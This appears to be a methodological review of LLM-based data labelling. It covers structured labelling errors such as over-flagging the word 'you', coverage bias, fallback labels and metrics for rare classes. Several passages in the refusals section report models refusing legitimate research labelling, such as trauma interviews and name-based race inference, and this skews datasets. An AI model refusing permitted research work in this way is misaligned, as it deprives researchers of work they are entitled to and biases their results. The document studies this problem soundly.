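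The classifier trained on LLM labels scored 0.662 on BABE's test sentences, and the one trained on expert labels scored 0.678. The expert-trained classifier had an advantage there because its training sentences also came from BABE. On a second dataset, BASIL, the LLM-trained classifier scored higher, at 0.205 against 0.174, but both scores are poor.

Horych and colleagues also trained a classifier on only 3,000 of the LLM labels. It scored 0.638 on BABE and 0.201 on BASIL. Eleven times as many labels therefore closed somewhat more than half of the gap on BABE and made almost no difference on BASIL. The LLM-trained classifier also had lower precision than the expert-trained one (0.875 against 0.916) and was more affected by irrelevant changes. When the researchers replaced the name of one minority with another, it gave a consistent answer 85% of the time, against 90% for the expert-trained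 classifier. However, it was much better at detecting loaded words that the researchers had inserted into neutral sentences. These figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A classifier can end up better than its labels because training can cancel out some labelling errors. The media bias classifier scored 0.662 on BABE, compared with 0.639 for the vote of the three LLMs that had labelled its training data. A classifier learns patterns, so it learns little from mistakes that follow no pattern.

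In the TikTok study, some labelling mistakes did follow a pattern. In every version of the LLM labels, the share of border control comments marked as hostile was 45 to 63 percentage points above the human rate. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the pattern and had four to five times as many false alarms in that topic as its size would predict, compared with 2.4 times for those trained on human labels. They were also more confident in their mistakes. With GPT-5.2's labels, they gave 11% to 30% of their wrong answers with over 90% confidence, against 2% to 14% with human labels. A moderation team that reviews only the doubtful cases would therefore see fewer of the errors. None of this had much effect on the overall scores. Border control made up about 1% of the test comments, and leaving it out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004.

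A labelling error is structured if its frequency depends on a feature of the item, such as its topic. The effect of structured errors is easiest to see when the labels are used to compare groups or measure a trend. For comparison, suppose the errors have no structure, and a labeller finds 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others, regardless of the comments' other features. If 10% of early comments and 20% of late ones are toxic, it flags 12.5% of the early comments and 20% of the late ones. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to 7.5, which is 10 × (0.80 − 0.05), but the labels still show more toxicity among late comments.

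Now suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread, but that the labeller wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic opening comments and that this error rate grows by one percentage point with each level of replies. The labeller would then flag 12.5% of opening comments and 17.9% of comments six levels down. Its labels would show toxicity rising by 0.9 points per level, although the true rate is constant. A larger dataset would show the same false rise with a smaller margin of error.

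This second example comes from Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, who also derive an exact formula for the effect. Let Zᵢ be 1 if human raters call comment i toxic and 0 if they don't, and let Yᵢ be the LLM's answer for the same comment. A trend L is a weighted sum of the labels. For the trend with reply depth, the weights wᵢ are negative for comments near the top of a thread and positive for deep replies, and they add up to zero. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the LLM's recall, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-toxic comments that it wrongly flags. The distortion of the trend is then:

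L(Y) − L(Z) = (TPR − FPR − 1) × L(Z) + S₀ + S₁

S₀ = the sum of wᵢ × (Yᵢ − FPR) over all non-toxic comments

S₁ = the sum of wᵢ × (Yᵢ − TPR) over all toxic comments

If the errors are unrelated to depth, S₀ and S₁ are zero on average and the formula reduces to L(Y) = (TPR − FPR) × L(Z). The LLM's labels then show a weaker version of the true trend, with the right sign as long as TPR is larger than FPR. If the LLM wrongly flags deep replies more often than shallow ones, S₀ is positive and raises the measured trend. If it is better at spotting toxic comments deep in a thread than near the top, S₁ does the same. Labelling errors can create or reverse a trend only through these two terms.

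### The word "you"

Yue and Vance tested whether LLMs can replace Perspective, a Google toxicity scorer that shuts down at the end of 2026. Much of the research on online conversations has used Perspective, and a common finding is that discussions become more toxic as they go on. Yue and Vance took 1,251,487 comments on news articles from 270,967 reply threads. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question about each comment that crowd workers had answered. Most of the comments had toxicity ratings from at least four workers.

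Haiku treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater judged against the others, the rate rose from 6% to 10%. Haiku flagged even friendly comments, such as "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but did not flag that sentence when "they" replaced "you".

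People say "you" more often when they are replying to someone. The word appeared in 23% of non-toxic comments at the top of a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore flagged comments as toxic more often deeper in threads, and its labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points per level. The human labels show it falling by 0.12 points per level.

Haiku caught about 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others. If its errors had been unrelated to depth, its labels would have shown a fall of about 0.06 points per level, half the true figure. But its errors did vary with depth, and false alarms on deep replies (the term S₀ in the formula) made up 90% of the distortion.

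To test whether the word itself was responsible, Yue and Vance took a 5% sample of the data and replaced "you" with "they" in all 24,116 comments that contained it. This removed two thirds of Haiku's distortion. Replacing "they" with "you" in harmless replies raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

The evidence suggests that Haiku isn't noticing real rudeness that the raters missed, even though each rater saw the comment without the one it replied to. Among the comments where no rater found anything wrong, Haiku flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those with four or more. A second group of raters saw the preceding comment as well for some of the replies, and their labels also fall slightly with depth.

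The usual remedies mostly increased the distortion. Showing Haiku the preceding comment raised it among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself added 0.26 points, and extended reasoning added 0.83.

Other models share Haiku's problem, but its size varies with the model and the source of the text. When Yue and Vance made seven LLMs flag as many comments as the human raters had, each flagged non-toxic comments with four or more instances of "you" at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. Labels from six of the seven gave a trend that was too high by 0.18 to 0.49 points per level, while Gemma 3's labels caused no detectable distortion. Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, though by a smaller margin that seldom changed the direction of a trend. The effect disappeared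 in conversations with chatbots.

With errors like these, more labels make a wrong conclusion more certain. In random samples of 10,000 news comments, the result from Haiku's labels (a significant rise, a significant fall or neither) differed from the result from human labels 70% of the time. In samples of 100,000, it differed every time. The share of samples in which one set of labels showed a significant rise and the other a significant fall grew from 7% to 48%.

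A simple count of toxic comments also goes wrong. Haiku flagged 22% of the comments as toxic, and the raters flagged 7.6%. If the goal is to measure the raters' judgement, a random sample of 400 comments with human labels would come within about 2.6 points of the right figure 95% of the time. At the prices of the TikTok study, four human labels for each of those comments would cost about $133 in total, even though each human label costs about 80 times as much as an LLM label. Labelling 1.25 million comments with an LLM would cost about $1,250, and the resulting figure would be off by 14 points.

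### Why overall agreement doesn't reveal it

A careful project would compare the LLM's labels with a few hundred human ones before relying on them. This usually gives one figure for overall agreement, which depends on the number of errors, not where they occur. A labeller that flags the right number of news comments with a kappa of 0.9 mislabels only about 1.4% of all the comments. But if its false alarms are all in deep replies and its misses are all near the top of threads, it can turn the slight fall into a rise of 1.65 points per level. If the errors were the other way round, the measured fall would be 1.30 points per level.

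That is an extreme case, but agreement was a poor guide among real models too. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged the highest-rated ones, it agreed with people better than Gemma did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. Yet Haiku's labels rose by 0.23 points per level, while Gemma's fell by 0.22 and the human labels on the same sample fell by 0.16. Choosing a prompt by agreement can mislead in the same way. Adding eight labelled examples to Haiku's prompt raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27, but also raised the distortion by 0.29 points per level.

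Agreement is still worth measuring. When Yue and Vance compared a wider range of labellers, including older toxicity classifiers, higher agreement was associated with less distortion in six of their seven sets of comments. But agreement is not enough to choose between several LLMs with similar scores.

Knowing the overall error rates doesn't solve the problem either. The textbook correction divides the measured trend by TPR − FPR. This works for errors without structure because it reverses the shrinking they cause. For Haiku, it also enlarges the part of the trend that comes from structured errors, turning a false rise of 0.93 into one of 2.02.

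Checking the errors against the feature being studied does reveal the problem. One way is to measure the trend only among comments that people consider non-toxic, where a labeller should find no trend. In those comments, a single human rater's flags rose by 0.01 points per level, and Haiku's by 1.02. Using a method they call Threadsafe, Yue and Vance could rule out Haiku's rise with about a thousand human labels placed where they matter most for the trend. Such checks are difficult for full automation because they all need human labels. The project also has to think of the right feature first, and few people would have thought of "you".

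### Tests labelled by another model

A project without human labels may use a second, stronger model as the reference. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, did this for a family of small models that label training documents for other language models. The small models label each document for 18 properties, such as its educational value, its commercial bias and whether it contains personal information. Several leading LLMs produced nearly all of the training labels, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the 3,000 test documents. The largest small model scored 0.779 overall for agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, higher than Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers used that model to label over three billion documents.

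In this kind of test, a mistake that both models make counts as a correct answer. Suppose two models each label 1,000 documents as safe or unsafe, and each gets 150 wrong. If they share 100 of those mistakes, each model makes 50 that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 100 documents. They therefore agree on 90% of the documents, although each is right on only 85%. If they share all 150 mistakes, they agree on every document and each is still right on only 85%.

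Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They trained their small models on labels from leading LLMs and tested them against labels from another leading LLM, so all of these models may share the same biases. They had not yet tested whether selecting documents by these labels produces better language models, which would have provided more independent evidence.

Different models may well share errors, because all seven LLMs that Yue and Vance tested were biased against comments containing "you". Someone who doubted Haiku's rising trend might have checked it with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model. Sonnet flagged 17% of non-toxic comments without "you" and 52% of those with four or more uses of it. Its labels also showed toxicity rising by 1.24 points per level, so the check would have seemed to confirm Haiku's mistaken trend.

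## Coverage bias: the items that never get a label

An item without a label usually drops out of the analysis, whereas a mislabelled item stays in the dataset, where someone may notice the mistake. Missing labels lower coverage, the share of the intended dataset with a usable label, whether right or wrong. Coverage bias is the distortion that arises when the unlabelled items differ from the labelled ones.

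Coverage is measured against all the items a project intended to describe, including those it never collected. If a project wants to describe all Reddit posts about immigration, collects 80% of them and labels 95% of those, its coverage is 76%, although the figure in its own log will be 95%. Any stage that loses items can cause coverage bias, not only a pre-screening filter.

"Coverage" has two other meanings in research on automated labelling. For a classifier that can decline to answer, coverage is the share of items it answers. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, used several tools to infer the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names, then compared the results with what the voters had reported. A small neural network called pyethnicity was right for 78.5% of all the voters, and for 94.1% of the half it was most confident about. Low coverage of this kind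 can be deliberate, and the figure ignores anyone who was missing from the data to begin with. In statistics, coverage is the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value, and it can be poor even if every item has a label. In the worst of Yue and Vance's simulations, an established method produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 55% of the time.

### How missing labels distort an average

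Suppose a project labels a share c of its items and gets every label right. The average is m₁ among the labelled items and m₀ among the unlabelled ones, so the true average is:

m = c × m₁ + (1 − c) × m₀

The project can only report m₁. Its error is therefore:

bias = m₁ − m = (1 − c) × (m₁ − m₀)

The bias is zero if every item has a label, or if the unlabelled items have the same average as the labelled ones. Losing half the items by chance makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

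Suppose 95% of 10,000 posts get a label. True cases make up 2% of the 9,500 labelled posts and 20% of the 500 unlabelled ones. The rate estimated from the labelled posts is 2%, but the true rate is 2.9%, a bias of 0.05 × (2% − 20%) = −0.9 percentage points. The unlabelled posts are 5% of the dataset but contain 100 of the 290 true cases, about a third. Recall would be only 66% even if every label were correct.

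In practice, nobody knows the 20% figure. If none of the 500 unlabelled posts were cases, the true prevalence would be 1.9%, and if all of them were, it would be 6.9%. The labelled posts alone can't narrow this range, which is always as wide as the share of missing labels, here five percentage points. A range this wide hardly matters for a class that makes up half the dataset, but it is more than twice the estimate for a class at 2%.

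### Missing labels and wrong labels

Most projects have both missing and wrong labels, and the two problems need different remedies. Pipal and colleagues could measure them separately because they knew each voter's reported race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for 50.5% of the voters, refused for about 21% and answered "Unknown" for about 29%. It labelled 82% of the Hispanic voters but only 25% of the Black voters. Black voters made up 27.8% of the sample but, by these figures, 13.8% of the voters with a label, so their apparent share would have halved even if every label had been correct.

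Missing labels can also distort estimates of the differences between groups. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the gap calculated from Haiku's labels was 10.3 years. Of the six extra years, 4.4 came from missing labels and the rest from wrong ones. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it labelled were younger than Black voters overall. The usual correction, giving more weight to groups with few labels, doesn't help here because the chance of a missing label depends on age within each group.

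Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's answers removed almost all of the error in the age gap, but it increased the error in the party registration gap. Black voters were 53 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. Haiku's labels alone understated this difference by 19 points, and the combined labels by 26. Filling in missing labels means labelling the hardest items, and many of those labels will be wrong.

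### Losses during collection

A keyword search misses relevant items that use other words, and these may well differ from the items it finds. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, works around this by combining three samples for each of three countries: 1,500 comments found by keyword, 1,500 drawn at random from the whole collection and 200 that contain none of the keywords. The keyword sample supplies plenty of gender-related comments for testing models, while the estimate of how common such comments are uses only the random sample.

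Another approach is to measure how much the choice of keywords affects the results. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) redraws its keywords at random 500 times, along with the posts they matched, and records how much the estimated prevalence changes. This gives a more realistic margin of error, but it can't account for posts that never entered the dataset.

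Random sampling also depends on the platform. While building *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a collection of German political TikToks, researchers found that the "random" mode of TikTok's research interface soon returned only posts they already had. They used the repeats to estimate how many posts it was drawing from. If two random samples of 100 posts have 25 in common, for instance, the pool contains about 400. They estimated 200 to 560 posts a day, while a full search with the same query found 6,000 to 20,000. They could not tell how posts got into the smaller pool, so they left the random samples out of the published dataset.

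Language filters are another common source of loss, though there are good reasons to use them. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) keeps only English Reddit posts, partly because keywords such as "gay" also occur in Filipino, Spanish and French. Filters work less well when people mix languages. For *TurEngMix* (2026), a dataset of posts that mix Turkish and English, researchers used a language detector and two rounds of GPT-4o checks to find such posts. They then read 100 of the kept posts and 100 of the discarded ones, and found that 71 of the kept posts and 22 of the discarded ones mixed the two languages. If a filter like this discards three posts for every one it keeps, it loses nearly half of the mixed-language posts.

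For a small language, a dataset may leave out more material than it includes. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) applies a new filter to documents removed for doubtful quality from FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of web pages. The documents that passed would nearly double the Mauritian and Haitian Creole collections. For Lesser Antillean Creole, they outnumbered those kept in FineWeb-2 by more than nine to one.

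### Refusals and blocked content

LLMs sometimes refuse to label a text because of what it contains. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests. Descriptions of the violence set off most of the refusals, even though the prompts presented the task as research. Explicit language and African American English also set off refusals, as did talk of sex and race, which were central to the original study. For some of the men, up to 65% of their account went unlabelled.

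The quality scores did not reflect this. The best runs of both models still found all 11 themes that human coders had identified, and across 118 runs the refusal rate was almost unrelated to the scores. This makes sense, because a theme that recurs throughout 21 hour-long interviews will probably appear in some excerpt that the model accepts. But a count of how often the men described violence, based on the same output, would probably be much too low.

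A refusal rate of 44% is probably near the high end. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts, each with nine ordinary tasks such as translation and summarising. For each text, Llama 3 produced harmful output on an average of 0.2 of the nine tasks, and Qwen3 on 3.9. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also often carried on with the task. Chu and colleagues regard this as a safety problem and want models to stop when given such material. But a model that carries on is more useful for a project that labels hate speech or threats, and a safety update could lower its coverage.

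Refusals also depend on the texts and the prompt. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful texts in a harmless form. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts in one dataset and 32.5% in another that mentioned far more social groups. In the voter study, one wording of the request made Haiku refuse 99% of the names. Adding the voter's county should have made the task easier, but it cut coverage from 54% to 31%, perhaps because the request then looked more like a question about an identifiable person. Pipal and colleagues also found that every wording that reduced refusals made the remaining labels less accurate.

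Sometimes the provider blocks a text before the model can answer. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested seven models on posts from the social network Bluesky. In the test on threats, Microsoft's content filter blocked between 255 and 324 posts, depending on the model, while Google's blocked none. The researchers counted every blocked post as a threat. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) similarly records a "hateful" label for each of 144 refusals to classify a meme. This may be a fair guess, but it replaces a missing label with one that could be wrong, and the reported accuracy then partly measures the filter. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, counting the 500 unlabelled ones as cases would give a prevalence of 6.9%, further from the truth than leaving them out.

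Leaving refusals out is more common. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which studies posts edited by LLMs, removes refusals "to avoid biasing our results". Keeping them would distort the results, since a refusal message isn't an edited post. But removing the post also biases them if, for example, offensive posts are more common on one side of a debate.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested three models for bias by asking about people with mental health conditions who were either American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of questions, about what help to give, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Bias tests often discard refusals before scoring, and would then miss this difference. Scoring the refusals was also misleading,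 because the LLM judges that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones rated most refusals as unbiased. This made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer than it did when refusals were discarded. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome, which seems right for labelling projects too.

### Invalid and unfinished answers

Many invalid answers are only a formatting problem. Chou and colleagues asked for "yes" or "no" and also accepted variants such as "Response: yes", which a stricter program would have rejected. Unfinished answers are harder to recover. The researchers stopped each model after 10,000 tokens and excluded the affected posts. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, reached the limit on 43 posts in the rudeness test, 12 in the intolerance test and 5 in the threats test. Rudeness was also a harder category, with the models matching Bluesky's moderators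 on 84% to 91% of posts, compared with up to 98% in the other tests. A reasoning model may well run longest on the posts that are hardest to judge, in which case a token limit disproportionately removes difficult posts.

One invalid answer can remove more than one item. Yue and Vance needed complete threads for part of their study, so they dropped 198 threads in which Claude Sonnet had failed to choose a listed option for at least one comment. As expected, toxic comments were more common in those threads (9%) than in the sample they kept (7.5%), but the loss was harmless. The sample still had 13,467 threads, and even if the dropped ones had held 5% of all the comments, excluding them would have lowered the measured toxicity rate by only 0.05 × (9% − 7.5%), less than a tenth of a percentage point.

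### Dropping the doubtful items

Researchers also discard labels on purpose. They often keep an item only if several models agree on its label or if the model reports high confidence. Suppose that 90% of items are easy and 10% are hard, and that three models choose between two labels. Each model is right on 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent. All three agree on 86% of the easy items but only 28% of the hard ones. Keeping only those items raises accuracy from 91.5% for a single model to 99.2%, but it also reduces the share of hard items from 10% to 3.5%.

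The rule removes hard items by design, because it treats disagreement and low confidence as signs of a bad label. It often removes unusual items too, because a model has seen few similar examples. Letting a model answer "Unknown" has much the same effect without any extra rule. Haiku labelled 62% of voters whose race a simple surname tool got right, but 30.5% of those the tool got wrong.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) used a different quality rule in *DSEBench*. To train search engines that find datasets, they had an LLM judge 337,976 combinations of a search query, an example dataset and a candidate dataset. The model rated how relevant the candidate was to the query and how similar it was to the example. The researchers then discarded ratings that conflicted with the wording, such as "relevant" for a candidate that contained hardly any of the query's keywords, and kept 122,585 combinations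 (36%). In a manual check, accuracy was 73% for relevance and 69% for similarity before this filtering, and more than 85% for both afterwards.

That improvement is the main defence of such rules. A classifier learns errors from wrong labels, so a smaller, cleaner training set can be better than a large, noisy one. Shi and colleagues also applied the rule only to training data. Students labelled all 7,415 combinations in the test set by hand, so it still contains the difficult ones.

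However, the final dataset must be missing at least 124,000 correct relevance ratings, since about 247,000 of the original ratings were correct at 73% accuracy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may remove good ratings. The ratings most at risk are those where wording and meaning diverge, such as one that matches a dataset on "road collisions" to a search for "car accidents". A search engine needs such examples to learn anything beyond matching keywords.

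Such rules are harder to defend for test data. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) uses texts with two ratings of how hateful they seem and keeps only those rated low on both or high on both, "to ensure a higher quality evaluation set". This cut the set from 940 texts to 740. A safety system tested on the remaining texts will probably score better than it would in use, because the borderline texts have been removed. Dropping doubtful items is even worse when estimating prevalence, because the formula for coverage bias applies in full and the doubtful items are seldom a random selection.

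### What a dataset should report

A dataset should come with a count of the items lost at each stage and the reason for each loss. It helps even more to label a random sample of the lost items by hand, as *TurEngMix* did. The table below uses invented figures for a project that set out to label 100,000 posts.

| Stage | Reason for loss | Posts lost | Cases per 100 lost posts checked | Estimated cases lost |
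|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Language filter | 8,000 | 3 | 240 |
| Labelling | Refused or blocked | 1,840 | 22 | 405 |
| Labelling | Invalid or unfinished answer | 460 | 6 | 28 |
| Quality rule | Models disagreed | 9,700 | 12 | 1,164 |

The remaining 80,000 posts have a prevalence of 2%, or 1,600 cases. Adding the estimated 1,837 lost cases raises the prevalence to about 3.4% across all 100,000 posts, so the finished dataset contains 80% of the posts but fewer than half of the cases. The coverage figure alone would not show this loss or where it occurred. Refusals affect fewer than 2% of the posts but account for about 12% of the cases, and the quality rule accounts for a third. Samples of 100 give only rough estimates, but they are enough to show which exclusions to investigate.

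If the project compares groups, it should give these counts for each group. It should also publish the rule it used to recognise a refusal. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", and the first version of their search missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because Llama's answers used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. With that version, Llama seemed to refuse questions about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as questions about Americans in the second set, when the correct figure was 1.76.

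## Rare cases: why they are mislabelled and why the loss is hard to see

A rare case is an item of a low-prevalence class, where losing a few items matters. Even a very good labeller has trouble with such classes. When a labeller gives a rare case the label of an ordinary item, no label is missing and most scores researchers use to judge labellers barely change, so the loss is hard to see.

### What low prevalence does to a good labeller

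Suppose an LLM labels a million items, of which 1% are true cases. Its recall is 90%, and it wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary items. It finds 9,000 of the 10,000 cases, but it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 ordinary items. Only 9,000 of its 28,800 flags are right, a precision of 31%. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate (here 2%), then:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

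The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to a million items at four levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Cases found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% | 94.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83.3% | 97.2% | 90% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31.3% | 97.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

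As cases become rarer, the labeller's accuracy rises while its precision falls sharply. At 1% prevalence it is less accurate than a labeller that always answers "no", even though it finds 9,000 cases that the other misses. Compared with always answering "no", each correct flag removes one error and each false flag adds one, so a labeller is more accurate only if more than half of its flags are right.

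This makes accuracy a bad guide for choosing a prompt. At 1% prevalence, a stricter prompt might cut recall to 30% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. Accuracy would rise from 97.9% to 99.2%, but the dataset would lose 7,000 of its 10,000 rare cases instead of 1,000.

The same problem affects single items. Suppose a phrase is 20 times as common in hateful comments as in others. A comment with that phrase is 95% likely to be hateful if half of all comments are hateful, but only 17% likely if 1% are. In the second case, a labeller that tries to be right as often as possible should answer "no", and it will miss every hateful comment in which the phrase is the only evidence. An LLM may not reason this way, but a researcher who rewrites its prompt until accuracy peaks will push it towards answering "no" in such cases.

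### Fallback labels

Labelling instructions often name a fallback label for the labeller to give when unsure. Every item then gets a valid label, but unclear cases of a rare class are labelled as the ordinary class.

Suppose 1% of a million items are true cases, and an LLM cannot confidently classify half of these or 5% of the other items. If it labels all the uncertain items "No" and the rest correctly, it misses 5,000 of the 10,000 true cases but is still 99.5% accurate. If it could label the uncertain items "Unclear" instead, it would set aside 54,500 items, about 9% of them true cases. Those items would lack yes-or-no labels, but the project team could count them and check a sample.

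*MultiSoc-4D*, the Bengali test described earlier, studied fallback labels in more than 58,000 comments from six social media platforms. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labelled a quarter of the comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm, and all four labelled a shared sample of 20%. Their instructions were to choose "Other" for unclear topics, "Neutral" for unclear sentiment and "No" for unclear hate or sarcasm. The models labelled 95.4% of comments "No" for hate and 96.4% "No" for sarcasm.

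People also labelled 500 comments. Besides missing 79.9% of the hateful ones, the models missed an average of 75% of the 35 sarcastic ones. How often each labeller used four of the labels varied a great deal:

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| "Other" topic | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
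| "Neutral" sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |

The researchers conclude that the instructions pushed all four models towards the fallback labels, "Other" and "Neutral". This fits ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but Claude chose those labels much less often than people did.

Claude labelled 33 comments as sarcastic, close to the human count of 35, but they may not be the same comments. The four models missed 75% of the sarcastic comments on average, so together they made 35 correct sarcasm labels out of a possible 140. The other three models used the label only 21 times in total, so Claude must have found at least 14 of the 35 sarcastic comments, but it could have missed as many as 21. A similar count is therefore weak evidence that a labeller has found the right items.

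Agreement between the models was also misleading. On the study's measure of full agreement among all four, they scored 96% for "No" and zero for "Yes" on sarcasm, and 95% and 1.4% on hate. High agreement on "No" is easy to reach when a class is rare. Two labellers who each mark a random 3.6% of comments as "Yes" will agree on about 93% of all comments. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several labellers, was −0.001 for sarcasm, which means the models agreed no more than they would by chance.

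With 46 hateful comments, a single model's recall of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the models used the rare labels relative to people. Its text gives ratios of 0.20 for hate and 0.25 for sarcasm, while a table gives 0.30 and 0.38. The table matches the counts above. The figures in the text equal the models' recall, which is the share of human-marked comments they found, and were probably reported as ratios of counts by mistake.

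It is also unclear how much of the loss the fallback rule caused. The human labellers had the same rule and still marked 46 comments as hateful, and the researchers did not run the models without it. The models' prompt also included an instruction to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate" and a whole file of comments to label. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the models less likely to use the hate and sarcasm labels. Running the same prompt with and without the fallback rule would show its effect.

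Whatever causes the mislabelling, classifiers trained on such labels learn to ignore the rare class. When the researchers tested three sarcasm classifiers against the human labels, accuracy was 93% to 94% and macro-F1 was 0.48. Labelling every comment "No" would have given 93% accuracy and the same macro-F1.

### Averages that hide a small class

Macro-F1 counts every class equally. Weighted F1, another common average, weights each class by its share of the items. If a class makes up 1% of the items and its F1 drops from 0.9 to zero, weighted F1 falls by only 0.009.

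The two averages can favour different prompts. In *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (Post, Bontempo and colleagues, 2026), models labelled how sentences present events in time, for example as a state, a habit or a completed action. When the prompt included three examples per label instead of none, GPT-5 mini's weighted F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.60, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.46. Someone who compared only weighted F1 would conclude that the examples had helped, although average performance across the classes was slightly worse.

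That drop may be due to chance, because the rarest label occurs only 18 times in the 1,473 labelled events, which suggests perhaps three times in the test set. Rare classes can be difficult for people too. Agreement between the human annotators was clearly lower for three of the four smallest classes than for the large ones.

Averages can also hide an improvement. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had Llama 3.3 sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. "Other" made up 6.5% of the reports. In a development sample, the model labelled only 42% of the "Other" reports correctly and put another 30% under assassination. Tai and Li read some of the mistakes and traced them to the codebook's definitions, which described "Other" mostly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere and allowed "assassination" for any body found with bullet wounds.

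They rewrote both definitions. "Other" now had its own conditions, such as too little information about the attacker and the target, and "assassination" required a sign that someone had deliberately singled out the victim. On 1,045 new reports, recall for "Other" rose from 0.42 to 0.53 and its F1 from 0.43 to 0.54. These gains are hard to see in the overall scores. Weighted F1 rose only from 0.722 to 0.727. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, because a few of the 12 classes improved while others got slightly worse. Recall for government attacks on civilians, for example, fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

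### The most accurate model for a literature search

A systematic review aims to find every relevant study on a question, but most of the articles its searches return are irrelevant. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed earlier tests of LLMs that screened articles for relevance. In one test, the models screened 9,695 software engineering articles, of which 515 were relevant. In the last column below, missing one relevant article counts as much as needlessly checking ten irrelevant ones.

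| Model | Relevant articles found | Share lost | Irrelevant articles kept | Accuracy | Cost in needless checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 63.3% | 213 | 94.4% | 3,473 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 43.9% | 331 | 94.3% | 2,591 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 5.8% | 1,743 | 81.7% | 2,043 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 1.9% | 7,598 | 21.5% | 7,698 |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 100% | 0 | 94.7% | 5,150 |

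Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate model tested, but it missed 63.3% of the relevant articles. Rejecting every article would have been even more accurate, as is always true when fewer than half of the articles a labeller marks as relevant actually are. These models are old, and newer ones may well find more of the relevant articles, but accuracy would still be a poor way to choose between them.

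Madeyski and colleagues propose a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) that counts each relevant article w times:

weighted MCC = (w × TP × TN − FP × w × FN) / √[(w × TP + FP) × (w × TP + w × FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + w × FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of relevant articles that the model kept and missed, and FP and TN are the numbers of irrelevant articles it kept and rejected. With w = 10, GPT-4o scores highest, at 0.72, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.47. The ordinary MCC, with w = 1, favours GPT-4.1 mini, which missed 43.9% of the relevant articles. GPT-4.1 nano scores only 0.23 on the weighted MCC, despite its high recall, because it kept most of the irrelevant articles.

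Madeyski and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent reason for choosing a weight of ten, but the choice often makes little difference. The best model under ordinary MCC differed from the best under weighted MCC in 12 of the 22 reviews where a comparison was possible, and in each of those the best model had already changed by a weight of 6.4. On the simpler measure in the table, GPT-4o is the best choice if missing one article is as bad as making between about 7 and 293 needless checks, a range that probably covers most reviews.

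If papers published the four counts, readers could make this calculation with their own weights. Only 7 of the 29 papers on LLM screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined published them.

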